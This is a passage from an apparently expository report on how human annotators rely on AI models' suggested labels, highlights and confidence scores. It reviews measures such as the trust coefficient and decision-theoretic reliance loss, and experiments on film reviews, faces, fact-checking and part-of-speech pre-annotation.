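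| **Relative AI reliance** | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 63% | 0% | 100% |

The annotator scores the same as the copier on accuracy and the same as someone with perfect judgement on agreement. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also measures accuracy on only the cases of initial disagreement, but this doesn't separate the annotator from the copier either, since both are right on nine of the 17. Only the last two rows, read together, distinguish all three people and show what each does wrong.

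These measures require annotators to answer every item twice, which would be impractical for most annotation projects. Schemmer and colleagues also leave out cases in which the person and the model agree from the start, because nobody can then observe whether the person relied on the model or on her own judgment. That is reasonable, but the measures would miss any harm done when a wrong label from the model confirms a person's own mistake and stops her from reconsidering it.

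*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a person loses by following the model too often or too seldom, and how much by following it on the wrong items. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information, then calculates how well that decision-maker would do if forced to follow the model exactly as often as the person did.

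In the example, an ideal annotator with perfect knowledge would follow the model on nine of the 17 disputed reviews and get all 17 right. If she could follow it only seven times, she would get 15 right. The actual annotator also followed it seven times but got nine right. Two of her eight errors therefore came from following the model too rarely, and six came from following it on the wrong reviews. Guo and colleagues call the second amount discrimination loss.

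Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with a model's help. Participants followed the model more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall from the ideal came from following the model on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce it. The main estimate exaggerates what a real person could achieve because it gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. The result suggests that simply telling people to trust this model less would have helped little.

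They also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues that bears on whether asking people for a first answer changes what they do. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the model's recommendation with the question, while others answered before seeing it and then revised their answers. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups. This is reassuring, although the groups could have relied on the model differently and still been equally accurate.

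### The information transfer rate and the trust coefficient

Schmidt and Biessmann proposed a measure in 2019 that needs neither a questionnaire nor a first answer, so a company could calculate it in the background while annotators work. They reasoned that if people understand an explanation intuitively, they will reproduce the model's predictions quickly and accurately. Their information transfer rate combines speed and agreement:

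information transfer rate = I(H, M) ÷ t

H stands for the annotators' labels, M for the model's predictions, and t for the average response time in seconds. I is the mutual information, the amount that knowing one set of labels tells you about the other, measured in bits:

I(H, M) = Σ p(h, m) × log₂ [p(h, m) ÷ (p(h) × p(m))]

The sum runs over every combination of an annotator's label h and a model's label m, and p(h, m) is how often that combination occurs. If the two sets of labels are unrelated, p(h, m) equals p(h) × p(m), so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero.

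The formula becomes simpler when half of each set of labels are positive and the mismatches fall evenly on both labels. Let q be the proportion of reviews on which the labels match. Each of the two matching combinations then occurs with probability q ÷ 2, and each of the two mismatched ones with probability (1 − q) ÷ 2. Putting these into the sum gives

I = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

Labels that always match share 1 bit of information, labels that match 80% of the time share 0.28 bits, and labels that match half the time share none.

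To measure trust, Schmidt and Biessmann calculate the rate a second time with the true labels, Y, in place of the model's predictions. They divide the rate towards the model by the rate towards the truth:

trust coefficient = [I(H, M) ÷ t] ÷ [I(H, Y) ÷ t]

They take a coefficient above 1 to mean that people lean more towards the model's predictions than towards the truth, and one below 1 to mean that people rely more on their own judgement.

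They tested both measures on 1,024 film reviews of 400 to 1,000 characters. Nine Mechanical Turk workers labelled each review. The researchers randomly chose whether a worker saw plain text, text with three words highlighted by LIME, or text with three words highlighted by the covariance method. Workers never saw the model's prediction and could not see that a model was involved. The timer started when a worker clicked a button to reveal the text.

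| | No highlights | LIME | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| **Seconds per review** | 8.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| **Rate towards the model (bits per second)** | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| **Rate towards the truth (bits per second)** | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| **Trust coefficient** | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.22 |

Highlighting three words in yellow clearly helped annotators. Schmidt and Biessmann say that it more than doubled productivity, because the information that annotators' labels gave about the true labels rose from 0.028 to 0.060 bits per second. That is correct in bits per second, but mutual information grows faster than accuracy. Annotators went from about 5.3 to 7.6 correct labels per minute, an increase of 45%, which is still a large gain.

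A second task, sorting books into nine categories by their descriptions, produced smaller effects. With the covariance highlights, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 65.9%, time fell from 8.7 to 8.1 seconds, and the coefficient barely changed, from 0.95 to 0.96. Highlighting random words in the book descriptions reduced the rate towards the model by 4.5%, so the benefit depends on which words the method selects.

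For film reviews, the highlights that helped most also raised the coefficient above 1. Schmidt and Biessmann conclude that these annotators were biased towards the model's predictions even when the predictions were wrong.

### What the coefficient measures

The trust coefficient does not depend on how long people take to decide, although Schmidt and Biessmann say that it captures decision time as well as agreement, and that time is a crucial factor in trust. The coefficient is a ratio of two rates, both of which depend on the average response time, t. Both rates come from the same annotations, so t is the same in each and cancels, leaving I(H, M) ÷ I(H, Y). An annotator who considers each review for a minute and one who answers in two seconds will have the same coefficient if they give the same labels.

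The coefficient can also make a perfect annotator look far too distrustful. Miller describes a score of 1 as perfectly calibrated trust and anything lower as too much distrust. Suppose again that the labels are balanced and the model is right 80% of the time. A perfect annotator's labels share 1 bit of information with the truth and 0.28 bits with the model, so her coefficient is about 0.28. A pure copier's labels share 1 bit with the model and 0.28 bits with the truth, which gives about 3.6.

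In this balanced case, a coefficient of 1 means that a person's labels match the model's exactly as often as they match the truth. The two totals can differ only because of the model's errors, where a person can match either the model or the truth but not both. They are therefore equal only if she accepts exactly half of those errors. The annotator in the example did, so her agreement and accuracy were both 80%, and her coefficient was 1 if her errors fell evenly on the two labels. When she worked alone and shared only two of the model's ten errors, her coefficient was about 0.31.

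For the film reviews, this means that annotators gave the model's label on fewer than half of the reviews it got wrong when they saw no highlights, and on more than half when they saw the covariance highlights. The conversion is approximate because their mistakes were not balanced. With those highlights, they labeled 92.4% of positive reviews correctly but only 76.8% of negative ones. The result still points to a marked increase in shared errors in the condition where accuracy was highest. The accuracy equation shows how shared errors and accuracy can rise together.

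The possible range of the coefficient also depends on the model. The film-review classifier was right about 87% of the time on its full set of test reviews. At that accuracy, a perfect annotator would score about 0.44, and one who always copied the model would score about 2.3. If the model was always right, everyone would score 1, however carefully they worked. Comparing coefficients across tasks or models is therefore unsafe, and the higher baseline for books does not mean that people trusted the book classifier more.

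Miller's most basic objection is that the coefficient measures agreement, not reliance. Annotators in the condition without highlights received no information from the model, so they could neither trust nor distrust it, yet their coefficients were 0.71 for films and 0.95 for books.

The difference between conditions is more informative than any single score. Because the researchers assigned the highlights at random, the rise from 0.71 to 1.22 is good evidence that the highlights moved people's labels towards the model's predictions, which is algorithmic bias in annotators in the sense of a shift. The rise isn't evidence of trust, because the workers had no reason to think that the yellow words came from a model. The highlights may have drawn their attention to words that favoured one label. Miller suggests a modification that would test reliance directly, in which the person sees the item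 without the explanation or prediction and decides whether to label it herself or leave it to the model.

### Angry and happy faces

In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) looked for the same effect in pictures. They asked 62 Mechanical Turk workers whether faces were angry or happy, with "I don't know" as a third option. The model classified only 59% of the 114 test pictures correctly, no better than the 61% it would have got by calling every face happy.

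The researchers compared three ways of scoring how much each pixel mattered to the model's prediction. The gradient method calculates how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel. Layerwise relevance propagation traces the output back through the network's layers and divides the credit for it among the pixels. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals as it works backward through the network.

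The screen hid the less important pixels instead of highlighting the important ones. Workers first saw the top 5% of pixels, and the share rose to 60% over ten steps. With ten pictures, three methods and ten steps, each worker judged 300 images. The explanation determined which parts of the face workers could see, but they did not see the model's prediction.

Guided backpropagation helped workers most. Those who saw the pixels it selected chose "I don't know" less often and gave more correct answers, especially when about 15% of the picture was visible. The gradient method helped least. When 60% of the pixels were visible, everyone recognised the expression, whichever method had selected the pixels.

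Biessmann and Refiano then looked only at pictures the model had misclassified. When between 6% and 19% of the pixels were visible, workers tended to give the model's wrong answer more often with guided backpropagation, the most helpful explanation method, than with the others.

The paper calls the method that did this "Guided BackProp" in the caption of the relevant chart but "Gradient BackProp" in one sentence of the text. The second name is almost certainly a slip for the first, because none of the three methods is called "Gradient BackProp" and the sentence just before it attributes the larger bias to Guided BackProp.

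The "I don't know" option raises a more serious doubt. With 6% of the pixels visible, workers gave a label in 663 of 1,860 responses and answered "I don't know" in the other 1,197. Accuracy fell as low as 20% in the hardest conditions, while guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the researchers must have counted "I don't know" as a failure to give the correct answer. If they calculated the overlap with the model's errors in the same way, a method could increase it just by encouraging people to answer.

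Suppose that, with each method, workers respond 100 times to pictures the model has misjudged. With the gradient method they give 30 labels, ten of them wrong, and with guided backpropagation they give 60 labels, 20 of them wrong. Every wrong label necessarily matches the model's, so the overlap doubles from 10% to 20% of responses. Yet a third of the labels are wrong in both cases, and guided backpropagation has not made anyone's judgement worse. These numbers are invented, but when few pixels were visible, almost twice as many workers did give a label with guided backpropagation as with the gradient method.

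Showing that an explanation misled people would require knowing what share of the labels they actually gave were wrong, which the overlap alone doesn't reveal. The experiment also used only ten pictures, of which the model probably misjudged about four, and Biessmann and Refiano describe the result as a trend. It is weaker evidence than the film-review experiment, where every annotator had to choose a label. The extra errors could still matter in practice, since a project manager can send an "I don't know" to someone else but may never notice a wrong label.

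The same study tested whether researchers could judge explanations without people. Biessmann and Refiano fed the partly hidden pictures to the model, which should still perform well if an explanation method has kept the important pixels. No method clearly scored best on these automated tests, and in some conditions the gradient method, which was worst for people, had the highest score. When Biessmann and Refiano published a shorter version in 2021, they put this mismatch in the title and left out the analysis of copied errors. A developer who selects explanations by automated scores therefore cannot assume that the explanations will help annotators, and the scores do not measure whether annotators copy the model's errors.

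### A field without a standard measure

Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behavior. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16, followed by overreliance in 13. Ten reported relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance, and only eight underreliance. They conclude that researchers have not agreed on what to measure and neglect people's failure to use good advice.

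It sorts the experiments by three views of reliance. Ten compare only the person's final answer with the model's, and ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two test whether the model dominates the person's decision, for better or worse. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), this last approach measures that influence with odds ratios instead of proportions. When someone replaces a wrong answer with the model's right one, Schemmer and colleagues call it "correct AI reliance", researchers who study dominance call it "beneficial over-reliance", and in this report it counts as appropriate reliance.

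Even the review defines overreliance in two ways. In its main table, overreliance is any case in which a person accepts wrong advice. In its appendix, it is the number of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements. The annotator in the example accepted five of the model's ten wrong labels, so her overreliance is 50% by the first definition. By the second it is 18%, because she changed three correct answers to wrong ones in 17 initial disagreements. The appendix also inverts the formula for weight of advice, so someone who moved halfway to the model's estimate would score 2 instead of 0.5. Anyone comparing published figures needs to check what the researchers counted and what they divided it by.

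Twenty of the 22 experiments asked people for a first answer before showing the model's. Where annotators can label each item only once, the practical alternative is to have a randomly chosen group work without the model. If, when the model is wrong, that group gives the same wrong label 20% of the time and the assisted group gives it 50% of the time, the 30-point difference estimates how much assistance increased shared errors. The same comparison on items the model labels correctly estimates how much assistance increased correct answers. Neither difference explains why a particular annotator agreed, but together they measure changes that overall accuracy can hide.

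## Two experiments that showed annotators a model's reasons and confidence

In 2020, Schmidt and Biessmann compared assisted annotators with an unassisted group, using the 50 film reviews described at the beginning. They published a second experiment the same year with Timm Teubner of TU Berlin, in which every participant saw the model's predicted label. In both experiments, the model was right on 80% of 50 short reviews, and the explanation consisted of three highlighted words. The results seem to conflict, because people who received more information about the model's output followed it more often in the first experiment but less often in the second.

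### More agreement without more accuracy

Schmidt and Biessmann had 248 Mechanical Turk workers complete a gambling task that measured their attitudes to risk, then label the reviews. They randomly assigned each worker to one of three screens. The first showed only the review, the second added the model's label and highlighted three words chosen by the covariance method, and the third also showed the model's confidence score. The workers did not see the correct labels during the experiment, so they could judge the model only by comparing its answers with their own reading of the reviews.

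Workers who used either assisted screen agreed with the model more often than those who saw only the text (p < 0.001 for each screen, corrected for multiple comparisons). Their accuracy was slightly lower, but not significantly.

The design partly explains the lack of improvement. People working alone typically get 75% to 80% of such reviews right, so someone who copied every label from a model that was right on 80% could gain at most five percentage points. The 2019 experiment, in which highlighting did raise accuracy, left more room for improvement because its model was right on about 87% of the full set of test reviews. An annotator who follows a model no more accurate than she is will improve only if she can tell when it is wrong.

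Schmidt and Biessmann then separated the reviews that the model had labelled correctly from those it had mislabelled. On the mislabelled reviews, assisted workers gave the correct label less often and therefore, since there were only two labels, the model's label more often (p < 0.001 for both). On the correctly labelled reviews, the extra information had no significant effect, so the additional agreement with the model came mainly from workers copying its errors.

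Overall accuracy reflected little of this because the model was wrong on only ten reviews. If each worker had copied two more of the model's errors, accuracy would have fallen by only four percentage points, and differences between workers could easily obscure a drop that small.

This is good evidence that the model's output caused errors. The text-only group read the same ten reviews, so the difficulty of the texts cannot explain why the assisted groups did worse on them. The main weakness is the small number of reviews. Testing 248 people gives a fairly reliable idea of how other workers would respond to the model's mistakes on these ten reviews, but not to ten different mistakes. Two or three unusually persuasive mistakes could account for much of the effect.

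### Certain and uncertain predictions

Someone running an annotation project does not know which of the model's labels are wrong, or there would be no need for annotators. But she usually does know how confident the model is. Schmidt and Biessmann therefore also divided the reviews by the model's uncertainty, which they measured as entropy:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to "positive". If the model is 98% confident in either label, the entropy is 0.14 bits. At 65% it is 0.93 bits, and at 50% it is 1 bit, the maximum. With only two labels, entropy always falls as confidence rises, so ranking reviews from highest to lowest entropy also ranks them from least to most confident prediction. Schmidt and Biessmann split the reviews at the median, with about 25 in each half, so "uncertain" means only that the model was less certain about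 those reviews than about the other half.

Workers who saw the model's output labelled more accurately than those who saw only the text in the half where the model was relatively certain (p < 0.001), but less accurately in the half where it was relatively uncertain (p = 0.018). The gain and the loss largely cancelled out, which is another reason overall accuracy barely changed.

The loss is easy to understand, since a model tends to make more mistakes when it is uncertain, and people who rely on it will copy more of them. On the intermediate screen, workers saw a label and three yellow words whether the model was almost sure or nearly guessing. It is more surprising that transparency reduced accuracy on the uncertain reviews even when workers could see that the confidence score was low, as they could on the fullest screen.

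Schmidt and Biessmann also found that workers agreed with the model less often when it was uncertain, and they conclude that uncertainty reduces algorithmic bias. That doesn't follow from the lower agreement alone. Someone who had never seen the model's output would probably also disagree with it more on these reviews, because it makes more mistakes there and some of the texts are ambiguous. The model's influence is the difference between assisted and unassisted workers' agreement with it on the same reviews. Schmidt and Biessmann do report that transparency increased agreement most where the model was certain, which better supports their conclusion.

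The results split by the model's certainty and by its correctness seem partly inconsistent. If assistance improved accuracy where the model was certain, it should have led people to accept more correct labels, but it had no significant effect on the reviews the model got right. Both results could be true if the benefit was limited to correct labels with high confidence. The difference may also come from the statistics. For the split by uncertainty, Schmidt and Biessmann used a chi-square test, which treats each label as a separate observation. The roughly 12,400 labels came from only 248 workers, and one person's labels tend to resemble one another, so the test can overstate how certain a result is. The loss of accuracy on uncertain reviews (p = 0.018) is more vulnerable to this problem than the gain on certain ones.

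### When everyone sees the label

For the second experiment, *Transparency and trust in artificial intelligence systems* (2020), Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. All of them saw the model's label with each review. The researchers independently varied whether participants also saw highlighted words and a confidence score, which gave four versions of the screen: the label alone, the label with highlights, the label with a score, and the label with both. This 2×2 design allows a researcher to estimate the effect of each addition separately. The Mechanical Turk experiment could not do this for highlights because they always came together with the label.

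Both additions made people follow the model less often, mainly on reviews where the model was right, so people lost correct answers without avoiding many wrong ones. In a short summary of the work, *Do we trust AI more if it’s more transparent?*, Biessmann, Teubner and Schmidt describe this as evidence that transparency does not necessarily increase trust. In this report's terms, reliance fell, and most of the fall was underreliance.

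Two of the reviews help show why highlights might put people off. In one, the model missed a negation, and highlighting the negated word may make such a mistake obvious to a reader. In the other, the highlighted words were unintuitive. Words that tend to accompany a label may not suggest praise or criticism to a reader, so seeing them highlighted gives her little reason to accept the label, even if it is right.

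The researchers also compared how often people made mistakes when the model was right and when it was wrong. Participants gave the wrong label on 6.2% of reviews in the first case and 37.4% in the second. Because there were only two labels, these figures determine the rest of the table:

| | Followed the model | Rejected the model's label |
|---|---|---|
| **Model was right** | 93.8% | 6.2% (underreliance) |
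| **Model was wrong** | 37.4% (overreliance) | 62.6% |

Biessmann and colleagues emphasise that people made up to six times more mistakes by following wrong predictions than by ignoring right ones. This is true of the error rates, but the model was right four times as often as it was wrong. In a batch of 50 reviews, following 37.4% of the ten wrong labels produces about 3.7 errors, and ignoring 6.2% of the 40 right labels produces about 2.5. Overreliance therefore caused about 60% of the mistakes and underreliance about 40%, so a designer who looked only at the sixfold difference might wrongly dismiss underreliance.

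Judging by the same figures, participants used the model rather well, although copied errors remained a problem. Their implied accuracy was about 88%, compared with 80% for the model and the 75% to 80% that people typically achieve alone. The average participant rejected roughly nine labels, of which more than six were wrong. Participants also accepted fewer than half of the model's errors, so by the trust coefficient, Schmidt and Biessmann's earlier measure, they agreed more with the truth than with the model.

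### What people do with a low confidence score

Biessmann and colleagues attribute the effect of the confidence score to participants not following the model's predictions when they saw high uncertainty, even though those predictions were often right.

With two labels, a low score is easy to misread. The model always chooses the label with the higher probability, so its score never falls below 50%, and a score of 65% means that, by the model's estimate, its label is nearly twice as likely to be right as wrong. If the scores are accurate, about 13 of every 20 labels marked 65% will be correct, and an annotator who treats 65% as a warning and always chooses the other label will get only about seven right. A low score is a good reason to read the review again, but not in itself a reason to think the label is wrong. If the annotator has a firm view of her own after rereading, she should probably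 prefer it to the model's label.

The confidence scores in these experiments may also have been somewhat too high. A model that is right on 87% of its test reviews will look overconfident on a batch selected so that it is right on only 80%, even if its scores are accurate in general. Annotators could not have known this, but it makes some scepticism about the scores more reasonable than it would be in ordinary use.

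*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) also found that low confidence scores made people more cautious, this time in breast cancer care. When the system's confidence was low, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less, and took longer to reach a diagnosis. The extra time is useful if it leads to a better decision, but caution doesn't guarantee that it will.

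*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which participants accepted recommendations with high confidence more readily than those with low confidence, which is how people ought to use a score. Their decisions still did not improve, because the cases that were difficult for the model were also difficult for them, so relying on their own judgement when confidence was low did not help. Film reviews may present the same problem, since mixed opinions and sarcasm can be hard for both a word-counting program and a hurried reader. A careful reader should still do better than the program when the difficulty is a simple "not".

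The same paper cites research in which hedged language similarly made people less confident in the system's answers. They accepted fewer of them but were no more accurate. A sign of uncertainty can therefore lower reliance overall without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, which is close to what happened in the Prolific experiment.

Showing people the model's uncertainty was more useful in a task where they could see and correct the mistake once they knew where to look. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 120 people review boxes that a model had drawn around objects in street scenes. Developers use such boxes to train self-driving cars. A model can identify an object as a cyclist with high confidence and still misplace the edges of the box. In half of the conditions, the researchers coloured each edge on a scale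 from blue, for low uncertainty about its position, to red, for high uncertainty.

Without the colours, annotators were less likely to change a box the more uncertain the model was about it. They spent their effort on boxes that were already good and left many doubtful ones alone. The colours reversed this pattern and improved the final boxes. The average overlap with the correct box (the shared area divided by the total area that the two boxes cover) was 86.9% for the model alone, 88.28% after ordinary review and 88.98% after review with the colours. The colours added only 0.7 percentage points, but this made the improvement over the model alone about 50% larger. Annotators also worked 7.2% faster with the colours.

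When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues accounted for the initial quality of the model's boxes, the improvement in quality was no longer statistically clear across all images, although it remained clear on images of medium and high difficulty. The gain in speed was borderline in their more careful analysis. The direct evidence about where annotators made changes is stronger, and it shows that they can use uncertainty to decide what to inspect.

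Two differences from film reviews probably matter here. An image contains several boxes, so it helps to know which to examine first, whereas the film-review annotator sees one text at a time and has to label it anyway. Also, someone who looks closely at a misplaced edge can usually see where it belongs, while rereading an ambiguous review may leave the annotator as unsure as before.

### Why the results point opposite ways

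The two film-review experiments appear to contradict each other largely because they compared transparency with different things. Each tested some of the possible screens and left out others:

| What annotators saw | Mechanical Turk experiment | Prolific experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Review only** | Yes | No |
| **Label** | No | Yes |
| **Label and highlights** | Yes | Yes |
| **Label and confidence score** | No | Yes |
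| **Label, highlights and confidence score** | Yes | Yes |

In the Mechanical Turk experiment, the second screen added both a label and an explanation, so the label alone might account for any increase in how often people followed the model. In the Prolific experiment, every group saw the label, so the comparison measured only what highlights and scores added.

Both results could be correct. Suppose people give the same label as the model on 70% of reviews when they see only the text, 85% when they also see the model's label, and 80% when they see the label with highlights. An experiment without the label-only condition would find that transparency increased agreement by ten percentage points, and one without the text-only condition would find that it reduced agreement by five. In this example, the label makes people more likely to agree with the model and the highlights give some of them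 a reason to disagree, but only an experiment with all three conditions can show this.

The experiments agree to some extent where they overlap. Both included people who saw the model's label and highlights, and others who also saw a confidence score. In the Prolific experiment, people followed the label less when they also saw the score. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, Schmidt and Biessmann observed that agreement with the model rose most among workers who saw the label and highlights without the score. This supports the Prolific result only weakly, because they did not test the difference separately for the whole group. The effect of highlights can't be compared across the experiments, because the Mechanical Turk experiment never showed the label without them.

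Payment is another likely reason for the difference. The Prolific participants received a bonus only if they labelled at least 85% of the reviews correctly, and the researchers told them that the model's accuracy was lower than that. They needed 43 correct answers out of 50, and copying the model every time would have given them only 40. The threshold is taken from the full paper, because the short summary differs and says that people were paid for each correct text.

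The model alone got 40 answers right. Participants added one correct answer for each wrong label they rejected and lost one for each right label they rejected, so to earn the bonus they had to reject at least three more wrong labels than right ones. The average participant rejected about 6.3 wrong labels and 2.5 right ones, which gives 43.8 correct answers, just enough for the bonus. The rule gave people a strong reason to look for the model's mistakes, and they may have used highlights and low scores to decide where to look. Some of those cues would have been misleading, which could explain why adding highlights and scores led people to reject labels that were right.

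If participants had been paid for each correct answer, copying the model would have been a sensible strategy for anyone who doubted that she could get more than 80% right. Annotators on ordinary projects usually earn the same whether or not they outperform the model, so it is risky to assume that they would react to highlights as the Prolific participants did.

Other research suggests that a bonus alone would not have been enough. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. They offered half of the participants £0.75 on top of the basic £1.95 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to how often people accepted wrong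 figures. The researchers suggest that it may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best on a difficult task.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) offered a larger reward in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their participants checked whether sentences written by Google's AI system Gemini were factually accurate, and those with a bonus could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. Among people working without assistance, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences that a fact-checking model had misjudged. But it did not protect participants from the model's influence. Those who saw the model's verdict and reasoning still did significantly worse on these sentences than people with the same bonus who worked alone.

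The Prolific experiment told people that the model was not accurate enough to earn them the bonus. Neither of these experiments did, and that information may have mattered more than the money. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated confidence affected whether people believed it was right, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. Being told how accurate a model is differs from watching it fail, but both give people a view of the model that does not depend on its confidence about the current item.

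Jain and colleagues included both people who worked alone and people who saw only the model's verdict, whereas each film-review experiment had only one of these comparison groups. They focused on 280 sentences for which the model's confidence was 62% or lower. On the sentences the model had misjudged, people who saw its verdict with written reasoning and evidence gave significantly fewer correct answers than people who worked alone. People who saw the verdict with a confidence score also gave significantly fewer correct answers, though the difference was smaller. People who saw only the verdict did worse too, but not by a statistically significant amount.

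The estimates do not support the conclusion that a model's verdict is harmless until a confidence score is added. Jain and colleagues used a scale where 0 means no change from working alone and negative numbers mean fewer correct answers. The effect of the verdict with a score was −0.356, which was statistically significant. The effects of the milder conditions, which included the verdict alone, ranged from −0.172 to −0.343. These were not statistically significant, but the largest was almost the same as the effect of the verdict with a score. The effect of adding reasoning and evidence was clearly larger, at −0.768 without a score and −0.636 with one.

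In this experiment, annotators copied more errors when they were given more explanation, the reverse of the Prolific result. The explanations were very different: a reader shown three highlighted words has to work out why they matter and may decide that they don't, while a reader given a written argument with quotations is told why, which is harder to dismiss. The model's confidence was also low on the sentences in this experiment, so the result might not hold for high-confidence predictions.

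### Whether 37.4% shows that the model misled people

Overreliance is defined as accepting a wrong label, so the 37.4% in the Prolific experiment counts as overreliance. The figure matters mainly as evidence that the model misled people, but some might have given the wrong label anyway. The experiment could not show how many, because everyone in it worked with the model's label.

Reviews that a model misclassifies may also be hard for people to classify. Some readers will misunderstand a sarcastic review, or one that praises the actors at length before condemning the film, particularly if they are in a hurry. So we should expect more human errors on the ten reviews the model got wrong, even if nobody saw its output.

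Schmidt and Biessmann's choice of reviews for the Mechanical Turk experiment gives a rough idea of how much this might matter. They selected reviews that between 50% and 100% of people had labelled correctly in earlier unassisted work, so unassisted error rates on individual reviews ran from 0% to 50%. If the Prolific experiment used the same or similar reviews, a rate of 37.4% on the ten that the model misjudged is well within that range.

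We can't tell from the published percentages whether the model's wrong labels misled people. Suppose that people working alone would have made mistakes on 22% of the whole batch, as in the 2019 experiment. If their mistakes were spread evenly, they would have been wrong on 22% of the reviews that the model misjudged, and seeing its label would have raised that by about 15 percentage points, to 37.4%. But if those reviews were harder and people would have been wrong on 37.4% of them anyway, the label did no harm. People's error rate on the other 40 reviews would then have been about 18% without the model, and its help would have reduced that to 6.2%.

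The fact-checking experiment shows that the second possibility is plausible. People who worked alone, without seeing anything from the model, gave the wrong answer on 38.5% of the sentences that the model got wrong and 28.7% of those it got right. The sentences that were hard for the model were evidently harder for people too. The 38.5% is almost exactly the error rate in the Prolific experiment. The tasks are too different for it to serve as a baseline for film reviews, but it shows that an error rate this high can arise without any influence from a model.

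Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by counting overreliance only as how much worse assisted people do than unassisted people on items the model gets wrong. By this measure, they found overreliance when participants saw the model's verdict, reasoning and evidence. The statistical estimate corresponds to a fall in accuracy on those items from 61.5% to roughly 43%. Attributing the entire error rate of about 57% to the model would have exaggerated the harm threefold, because the assistance added only about 18 points.

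For film reviews, the closest baseline is the text-only group in the Mechanical Turk experiment. Comparison with that group shows that seeing the model's label and highlights together increased copied errors, at least among those workers, so some of the 37.4% was probably also due to the model. But one cannot simply subtract the text-only group's error rate, because the Prolific participants came from a different website, could earn a bonus and knew that following the model would not earn it. All three differences might have made them read more carefully and make fewer mistakes even without assistance. A fifth group of Prolific participants, with the same bonus and only the text to read, would have provided the baseline.

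## What a suggested label does by itself, and where copied errors go

Neither film-review experiment compared people who saw nothing from the model with people who saw only its predicted label. Linguists have studied something close to this for years. They need large amounts of labelled text and want to get it cheaply, so they often have a program label every word and then ask people to correct the labels, a method called pre-annotation. The annotator sees the predicted labels without any highlights, confidence scores or explanation of how the program works.

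A suggested label can influence annotators through anchoring, the pull of a first answer on later judgement, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People who see a figure before estimating a quantity tend to give an estimate closer to that figure than they otherwise would. There is usually no halfway point between two labels, so an anchored annotator accepts the suggested one more often. If she sees "positive" next to a grudging film review, she may look for reasons to agree and never properly consider "negative". This can happen even if she doesn't have a high opinion of the model or know that a model produced the label.

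### Correcting a program's grammar labels

Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, measured how much time pre-annotation saves and how it affects accuracy. Their two annotators gave each word in a set of English sentences one of 36 grammatical tags, such as adjective or past participle. They either started from scratch or corrected the output of a tagging program. Fort and Sagot trained eight versions of the program on different amounts of text. The least accurate version tagged 66.5% of words correctly, and the most accurate tagged 96.4% correctly.

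Tagging ten sentences from scratch took one annotator about 7.5 minutes and the other about 11.5. When they corrected the best program's tags instead, both needed about 2.5 minutes. A much weaker version, trained on only 50 sentences and right on 81.6% of words, saved about as much time, and only the worst version slowed the annotators significantly. Fort and Sagot suggest that reading a sentence takes the same time however good the tags are, while correcting it takes longer when there are more errors. Once errors are fairly rare, annotators spend most of their time reading, so a better program saves little more.

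The effect on accuracy depended on the annotator:

| | From scratch | Correcting the program |
|---|---|---|
| **More accurate annotator, best program** | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| **More accurate annotator, weaker program** | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| **Less accurate annotator, best program** | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| **Less accurate annotator, weaker program** | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The less accurate annotator improved with either program. The more accurate one got worse with the weaker program, even though they had already tagged the same sentences from scratch and should have benefited from the practice. Fort and Sagot thought the new errors were so obvious that only a lapse in concentration could explain them, and both annotators said they had concentrated more when working from scratch. The study used only two annotators and 25 sentences per program, so the drop from 98.1% to 95.8% is only about 12 words.

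The type of error also changed. Working from scratch, the more accurate annotator made scattered mistakes. When correcting the best program's output, the same person tended to repeat one of its recurring errors, labeling past participles as adjectives. Pre-annotation can therefore make errors more alike without much changing their number.

Other projects have had good results with pre-annotation. Fort and Sagot describe the original work on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of labelled English, where tagging from scratch took twice as long as correcting a program's output and produced about 50% more errors. They also cite research by Rehbein and colleagues in which poor suggestions did not harm people's judgement overall. In *Pre-annotation Matters*, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff found that people labelling an Alsatian dialect adjusted how much effort they put into corrections to how good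 the suggestions seemed. Annotators often correct programs well, but the errors they leave in place are more likely to be the program's own.

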